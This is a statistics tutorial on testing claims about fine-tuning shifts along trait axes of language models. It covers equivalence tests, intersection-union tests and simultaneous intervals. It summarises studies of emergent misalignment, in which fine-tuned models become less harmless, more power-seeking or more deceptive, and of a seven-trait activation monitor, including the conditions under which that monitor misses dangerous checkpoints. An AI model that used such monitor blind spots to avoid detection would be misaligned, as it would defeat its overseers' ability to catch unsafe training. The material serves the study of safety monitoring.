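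These bounds can be strong even when no single axis is significant. If the 40 independent axes each read 1.5 and the team tests every group with the sum of squares, a group of $k$ axes has a sum of $2.25k$. For four axes that is 9.0, below the cut-off of 9.49. For five it is 11.25, above the cut-off of 11.07, and every larger group also exceeds its cut-off. The largest group that the procedure does not reject has four axes, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that at least 36 of the 40 axes moved, although it can't name any of them. It can also claim that at least six of any ten axes it picks moved. Real readings would scatter more, and correlated axes would need higher cut-offs, so the bound would usually be lower.

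The best test for groups depends on what the team wants to learn. Sums of squares work well for combining many small shifts. But if one axis has a statistic of 3.5 and the other 39 show only noise, the sum over all 40 is usually too small to be significant, and the procedure stops there. Using the largest statistic in each group would let the team identify that axis.

Forty axes form about 1.1 trillion groups, so nobody tests them all directly. Goeman and Solari describe shortcuts. In the example above, the team needs to check only the group with the smallest statistics at each size, because every other group of that size has a larger sum. For data with unknown correlations, *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (2018) gives permutation-based bounds and improves them with closed testing.

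If the team cares about types of traits rather than single traits, it can sort the axes into a few groups in advance and run one joint test per group. Chen and Qin designed their test for sets of related genes, with a Bonferroni or FDR correction across the sets. With five groups of eight axes, the team would test each group at 0.01. If the honesty group's result were significant, the team could claim that something changed among the honesty-related axes.

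### A monitor that uses seven axes together

Nghiem and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the claim that a pattern across axes separates dangerous from benign training, using a monitor that tracks seven traits. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They calibrated the monitor on four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mostly benign set with some answers to harmful requests, and school mathematics. They held out three more for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations.

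With three seeds per model and dataset, there were 48 calibration runs and 36 test runs. Each run used 1,000 examples, and the researchers saved 13 checkpoints per run, so the test set has 468 checkpoints. At every checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. Six percent is only about four answers, so labels near the threshold are noisy.

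Nghiem and colleagues first found the axis, a weighted combination of the seven traits, that varied most across the final checkpoints of the 48 calibration runs. It explained 78.6% of the variance. Training moved the models along this axis towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The axis barely changed when any one dataset was left out, with a cosine of at least 0.989 to the original.

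The seven trait axes overlap, which could make one combination dominant even if the models drifted in unrelated directions. To check this, the researchers replaced every drift with a random one of the same length and projected it onto the same axes. The dominant combination's share was below 54.5% in 95% of the random draws, compared with 78.6% for the real drifts of all models together. When they removed the overlap mathematically, the share within each model was still 67% to 98%, but the share for all models together fell to 56.9%. They compared only the uncorrected shares with the random drifts, so it's unclear how far 56.9% exceeds chance.

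A further check used the full activations instead of trait axes. The first component explained from 36.9% of the variance in Mistral to 77.9% in Gemma, compared with 95th percentiles of 13% to 24% for random drifts. But the random drifts are independent in every run, while three seeds on the same dataset probably drift in similar ways. If the seeds were identical and the four datasets moved a model equally far in four perpendicular directions, the first component would still explain a third of the variance, so Mistral's 36.9% is only weak evidence of a shared axis.

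**Predicting misalignment.** For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven shifts. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction is above 6%. Other inputs to the same type of monitor did worse on the 468 test checkpoints:

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | Safe checkpoints flagged (of 251) |
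|---|---|---|
| All seven shifts | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Position on the dominant axis only | 41 (18.9%) | 12 (4.8%) |
| Length of the whole activation drift | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Training loss | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) |

Seven axes for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The advantage therefore comes from both the choice of traits and the use of seven numbers instead of one.

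Two Llama models had moved about equally far along the dominant axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Their shifts on the seven separate traits did differ. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so the drop from 41 missed checkpoints to 4 is much better evidence that the full profile matters.

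The confidence intervals are based on resampling whole runs rather than checkpoints, because the run is the unit of replication. They are 0.4% to 3.6% for missed checkpoints and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms. They don't include uncertainty from the choice of prediction method. A second tree-based method had a miss rate of 2.3% and flagged 11.6% of the safe checkpoints, while a linear method had a miss rate of 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. On the calibration data, all three methods had similar balanced accuracies, from 70.5% to 71.7%, so those data gave little reason to expect the random forest to do so much better.

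The monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the measured misalignment in 16, earlier in four and later in four. All five false alarms were in runs that later became dangerous.

In the matched experiment on extreme sports, benign training also changed the profiles a lot, and in Llama the benign drift was 72% as long as the dangerous one. A joint test against the base model could therefore easily reject for both kinds of training. But benign training led to at most 0.5% misaligned answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for dangerous training, so a changed profile alone isn't a sign of danger. The monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

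Accurate predictions don't show which traits matter, either. A monitor that used only the honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility traits made the same decisions on the test set as the monitor that used all the traits. The ranking of traits by importance also differed between models, with a median correlation of 0.04.

The monitor can fail under other training conditions. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were misaligned before training.

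The monitor is a predictor and doesn't test a null hypothesis of zero shift. It flagged 2.0% of the safe checkpoints in these datasets, but this false-alarm rate isn't guaranteed to hold for a new dataset. An alarm therefore doesn't show that a recipe shifts the profile across seeds.

A team can still run a significance test on the monitor's output by freezing the monitor, applying it to new pairs of dangerous and benign runs, and testing the difference between the two predictions across pairs. This test needs no correction for the seven axes because the monitor combines them into one number by a rule fixed in advance. The extreme-sports experiment has only three pairs per model, so a sign-flip test within one model can't give a p-value below 0.25, however much the predictions differ.

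## Claims that every axis moved, that none did, or that only one did

The corrections and joint tests so far guard against reporting a shift that isn't there. They don't cover every error a team could make in claiming that fine-tuning on harmful medical advice moved the models along all 40 axes, along none, or along honesty alone. Each of these claims has its own null hypothesis, which determines whether the team has to correct for multiple tests.

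### Every axis moved

The claim that all 40 axes moved is false if even one true shift is zero, so the null hypothesis is that at least one axis did not move. The team rejects it only if all 40 tests reject, and it can run each of them at the full 0.05 level. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The proof, due to the statistician Roger Berger, takes three lines:

1. If the claim is false, some axis $k$ has a true shift of zero.
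2. The team makes the claim only if all 40 tests reject, which includes the test of axis $k$.
3. Therefore $P(\text{all 40 reject}) \le P(\text{test } k \text{ rejects}) \le \alpha$.

The proof doesn't need independent tests. Unlike with "at least one axis moved", an extra axis only gives the claim another chance to fail.

The US drug regulator, the FDA, applies the same rule to drugs that must improve several aspects of a disease. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, object that the rule can be far stricter than necessary. If a drug improves neither of two independent measures, the probability that one-sided tests at 0.025 both reject is only 0.000625. Testing each measure at $\sqrt{0.025}$, or about 0.158, would raise that probability to 0.025 and increase the power.

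But the looser level is safe only if the drug improves neither measure. If it clearly improves one and not the other, the team would falsely claim almost 16% of the time that it improves both. With 40 axes and an overall level of 0.05, the level for each test would be 0.93 by the same reasoning. If 39 axes had clearly moved and one had not, researchers would then falsely claim 93% of the time that all 40 had moved.

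The full 0.05 level is also valid only for one claim about a list of axes that the team fixed in advance. If 39 of the 40 tests reject, the team can't drop the last axis and claim the other 39. If it had instead planned a short list before training, naming only honesty and sycophancy, their p-values of 0.0004 and 0.023 would support the claim that both moved.

Long lists are very hard to pass. If every axis really moved and each test has 80% power, 40 independent tests all succeed with a probability of

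$$0.8^{40} \approx 0.0001$$

or about 0.01%. To have an 80% chance of success overall, each test needs 99.4% power, which takes about 2.6 times as many training runs. Correlation helps here, because correlated tests tend to succeed together. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.6, all 40 succeed about one time in four. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, a report by a drug-industry expert team, likewise warns that such requirements can reduce a trial's power substantially, depending on how the measures correlate.

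When a joint claim fails its test, we therefore learn little about which part of it is false. Luo and colleagues make this point about their own steering audit, in which every test must pass and a non-pass is only as informative as the weakest test.

### No axis moved

Forty non-significant results don't show that no axis moved. A Bonferroni-corrected test with 12 pairs misses most moderate shifts, and it would miss more with fewer pairs.

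No experiment can show that a shift is exactly zero. The team can show that a shift is too small to matter, if it says beforehand how small that is. An equivalence test does this with a margin $\delta$ and a reversed null hypothesis:

$$H_0: |\mu_j| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\mu_j| < \delta$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true average shift on axis $j$. The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One tests whether the shift is above $-\delta$ and the other whether it is below $\delta$:

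$$\frac{\bar{D}_j + \delta}{S_j/\sqrt{n}} > t_{0.95} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\bar{D}_j - \delta}{S_j/\sqrt{n}} < -t_{0.95}$$

For 12 pairs, $t_{0.95}$ is 1.796. Both tests must succeed, so this is an intersection-union test, and each test runs at the 0.05 level. The team gets the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The match is exact for this interval, but Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, call it a misconception that this is true of equivalence tests in general.

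For sycophancy, the 90% interval runs from 1.6 to 8.4. It extends past the margin of 5, so the team can't claim equivalence. If the average on a formality axis were 1 with the same standard error of 1.89, the interval would run from −2.4 to 4.4, and the team could claim that formality moved by less than 5.

An axis can also pass both a difference test and an equivalence test. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) compared two learning rates on 25 independently pretrained BERT models. On one language task, the accuracies differed by 0.0040, with a 90% interval of 0.0028 to 0.0052. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is real, but the whole interval is within the equivalence margin of 0.01.

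Knopov and Shvai treat the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. The margin is harder to set for a probe axis than for accuracy, because few people know how a shift of 5% of the activation length affects a model's answers. The team could use earlier fine-tuned models to find the shift at which behaviour began to change. Choosing the margin from the 12 pairs it is about to test would invalidate the test, since a wide enough margin makes any result pass.

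The claim that none of the 40 axes moved by more than $\delta$ combines 40 equivalence claims, one per axis. The team can therefore test each axis at 0.05 without dividing $\alpha$, provided that all 40 must pass. Drug regulators use this rule when a generic drug has to match the original on several measures of absorption. In *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2025) explain that a single measure of the distance between the two drugs is not enough, because it can look acceptable when one difference is large and the others are small.

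The rule becomes very conservative as the number of measures grows. Boulaguiem and colleagues recover some of the lost power by raising the level of each test until the overall error rate is 5%. In a study of a blood-thinning drug with four measures, the level rose from 0.05 to about 0.058. At that level the test established equivalence, which the ordinary test had missed because one interval reached −0.224, just past the limit of −0.223. The method assumes an invertible covariance matrix, so a team with 40 axes and 12 pairs can't use it.

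If the team instead wants to list whichever axes stayed within the margin, each axis on the list is a separate claim, and the tests need a correction such as Holm's. *An equivalence test between features lists* applies this kind of correction to comparisons between lists of genes.

### How many runs an equivalence claim needs

Equivalence is impossible to establish if the standard error is larger than $\delta/t_{0.95}$, even when the observed shift is exactly zero. With sycophancy's standard error of 1.89, no margin below 3.4 can ever pass. To have a good chance of passing, the team needs more room than that. Knopov and Shvai's design formula, adapted to matched pairs, is

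$$n \ge \frac{\sigma_D^2\,\big(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the within-pair differences, $\pi$ is the target power and $z$ stands for quantiles of the normal distribution. The formula assumes that the true shift is zero. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

Suppose all 40 axes are independent, as noisy as sycophancy, and truly unmoved. With 12 pairs, the team has 80% power for one axis at a margin of about 6. To have the same power for all 40 axes together, it needs a margin of about 9, nearly twice the shift observed on sycophancy. To use a margin of 5, the team would need about 17 pairs for one axis and about 35 for all of them. These counts are slightly higher than the normal-distribution formula gives because the team has to estimate the noise.

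Knopov and Shvai developed their method after one such failure. They had used AUROC, a score for how well a model separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, to compare two ways of training an image model. The difference was 0.0056, within the margin of 0.01, but with two runs per training method, the 90% interval was −0.032 to 0.043. In a simulation with the same noise, two runs per method established equivalence about 3% of the time, even when the training methods were identical.

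| Margin (AUROC) | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 5 |

These numbers are the best case. If the true difference were 0.0056, the power with 12 runs would fall to 36%, and reaching 80% power would take about 42 runs. The table's noise estimate also comes from only two runs per method, so the number of runs needed for a margin of 0.01 could be anywhere from 4 to several thousand.

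A pilot study helps in choosing the size of the main experiment, but it can underestimate the noise. Knopov and Shvai tested the whole procedure on 1,000 small image networks that differed only in their seed. With five pilot runs per method, the main experiment established equivalence in 60% to 66% of trials instead of the intended 80%, because many pilots had underestimated the noise. Planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

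Pairing runs by seed did not reduce the number of runs needed in two comparisons of training settings with ten shared seeds. The paired scores had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44, although ten pairs are too few to rule out zero correlation. If the true correlations are negative, a paired design needs more runs than an unpaired one.

Rare failures are a bigger danger for equivalence claims. If one training run in ten fails badly, five runs will contain no failure 59% of the time. The scores then look stable, and the equivalence test can pass far more often than it should.

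*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open-weight models, before and after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, though this result comes from only one seed. Its average shift was 0.001 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, and no behaviour shifted by more than 0.005 on average over the datasets. This is much better evidence of stability than a non-significant test, because the estimates are tiny and rest on about 400 test items per behaviour.

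Domingues and colleagues used one seed per dataset, so their intervals don't include variation between training runs. They also suspect that the training method was limited in how much it could change this model, since it left part of the network untouched in 48 of 64 layers. The result therefore supports a claim about this training recipe more than a claim that the model resists misalignment.

### Only one axis moved

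The claim that only honesty moved requires evidence of a shift on honesty and of equivalence on the other 39 axes. Researchers often support such claims with one significant result and a list of non-significant ones. For example, Singh and colleagues report that their reasoning score was significantly positive on maths problems and not significantly positive in seven of eight control conditions, which leaves the size of the control scores uncertain.

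In the running example, suppose honesty has an average difference of −10 and a standard error of 2, which matches its p-value of 0.0004. Honesty is the only axis that passes the Bonferroni threshold, but this does not support the claim that only honesty moved, because the interval for sycophancy reaches 8.4, beyond a margin of 5.

The shift on the named axis should also exceed the margin. Otherwise the team could claim that only honesty moved when honesty had shifted by 2 and another axis by 4. If the team named honesty in advance, it can use the 95% interval of −14.4 to −5.6, which lies entirely below −5, so this part of the claim passes. The other 39 axes must each pass an equivalence test at the 0.05 level. These tests need no further correction because the claim holds only if every part passes.

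If the team picked honesty because it stood out, it could have made any of 40 "only" claims, so the test on honesty has to run at 0.05/40. The equivalence tests need only a small adjustment, to 0.025, because a false claim is most likely to pass them when exactly two axes moved beyond the margin, and missing either one is then enough to produce a false claim. At 0.05/40, the interval for honesty runs from −18.6 to −1.4. The team can still say that honesty moved, but not that it moved by more than 5.

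Real profiles can look very selective. Averaged over the 13 datasets, fine-tuning shifted deception in Gemma-4-31B by 0.425, while none of the other seven behaviours shifted by more than 0.066. Domingues and colleagues don't claim that only deception changed. They would have needed a margin and repeated training runs to support that claim.

### One axis moved more than another

A significant result for honesty and a non-significant one for sycophancy can't show that honesty moved more, so the team has to test the difference directly. If the team expects both shifts to be positive, it can subtract one from the other within each pair and run a paired t-test.

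Honesty fell and sycophancy rose, so the team compares the sizes of the shifts. One shift is larger in size than another exactly when their sum and their difference have the same sign. The team can therefore require both to be significant at 0.05 in the same direction. The difference is $-10 - 5 = -15$ and the sum is $-10 + 5 = -5$, so the result depends on the sum.

The standard error of the sum depends on how the two readings vary together across seeds. If they are uncorrelated, the standard error is 2.75, which gives $t = -1.8$ and a p-value of about 0.10. If seeds that raise sycophancy tend to lower honesty, with a correlation of −0.6, the standard error is 1.74 and the p-value is about 0.015. The separate p-values for honesty and sycophancy are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether the sum differs from zero.

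Forty axes form $40 \times 39/2 = 780$ pairs, so a team that searches all of them for the most striking contrast needs a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00006. With 12 model pairs, that means a $t$ of about 6.2, and Bonferroni-corrected sign-flip tests can't reach the threshold. A planned claim that honesty moved more than every other axis requires all 39 comparisons to be significant, so each can be tested at 0.05.

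Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a cruder method. Domingues and colleagues treat models with overlapping 95% intervals as ties in their ranking. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the estimates differ by 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test detects a difference of 2.8. Declining to rank two models because their intervals overlap is therefore cautious, but the overlap doesn't show that the models are equal.

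Which axis moved furthest can depend on the unit. Suppose that, as a share of activation length, honesty moved by 10 and sycophancy by 5, and that the base model's readings vary across prompts with standard deviations of 8 and 2 on the same scale. Measured in standard deviations, sycophancy moved further, by 2.5 against 1.25. Dividing by activation length doesn't correct for this difference in spread, because the divisor is the same for every axis.

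Domingues and colleagues faced a similar choice for behaviour rates. They divide each change by the room left for it to grow:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

where $r_b$ and $r_b'$ are the rates of behaviour $b$ before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 10% to 46% and a rise from 60% to 76% both give 0.4. This matters for deception, whose rate was already between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, and they publish the raw changes as well. In Gemma-4-31B the ranking doesn't depend on the scale. Even at a starting rate of 70%, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of about 13 percentage points, and no other behaviour rose by more than 7.

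Neither unit measures how much a shift affects the model's output. As Luo and colleagues explain for steering, pushes of equal length along different directions can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. A team could rescale its axes so that equal shifts have equal effects on predictions, as Luo and colleagues did with their steering directions, or it could report two scales and claim only the orderings that hold on both. It should not rank axes by their t statistics, because a tiny shift can have a large $t$ if the axis has little noise.

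### Reporting several claims with simultaneous intervals

A team that wants to make several of these claims can publish the Bonferroni confidence intervals for all 40 shifts. In at least 95% of experiments, all 40 intervals contain their true shifts. When they do, every conclusion that follows from the intervals is true, including conclusions the team thought of only after seeing the data.

With a margin of 5, four axes might look like this:

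| Axis | Average shift | Standard error | Simultaneous interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −10 | 2.0 | −18.6 to −1.4 | Moved down, perhaps by less than 5 |
| Sycophancy | 5 | 1.89 | −3.1 to 13.1 | Undecided |
| Confidence | 3 | 0.4 | 1.3 to 4.7 | Moved up, but by less than 5 |
| Formality | 1 | 0.6 | −1.6 to 3.6 | Moved by less than 5, if at all |

The intervals for honesty and confidence don't overlap, so the team can also say that the two shifts differ.

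This flexibility makes the intervals wide. At sycophancy's noise level, a simultaneous interval can't fit inside a margin below 8.1, whereas a planned equivalence test of all axes can work with a margin of 3.4. A team with one main claim should use the test designed for that claim and keep the intervals for everything else.

In the following table, "planned" means that the team fixed the claim, the axes and any margin $\delta$ before seeing the results.

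| Claim | Null hypothesis | Test | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one axis moved | All 40 shifts are zero | Joint test or max-T | None beyond the test itself |
| Honesty moved | Its shift is zero | Paired t-test or sign flips | None if planned; Bonferroni, Holm or max-T if picked from 40 |
| Every axis moved | At least one shift is zero | All 40 single-axis tests must reject | None; each at 0.05 |
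| No axis moved by $\delta$ or more | At least one shift is $\delta$ or more in size | All 40 equivalence tests must pass | None; each at 0.05 |
| These particular axes stayed within $\delta$ | For each axis, the shift is $\delta$ or more in size | One equivalence test per axis | None if planned as one claim; Holm over 40 if picked |
| Only honesty moved beyond $\delta$ | Honesty stayed within $\delta$, or another axis did not | Shift beyond $\delta$ on honesty and equivalence on the other 39 | None if planned; otherwise 0.05/40 for the shift and 0.025 for each equivalence test |
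| Honesty moved more than sycophancy | Its shift is no larger in size | Sum and difference within pairs, on a common scale | None if planned; 780 comparisons if picked from all pairs |
| Several claims chosen afterwards | Depends on the claim | Simultaneous intervals | Already in the intervals |
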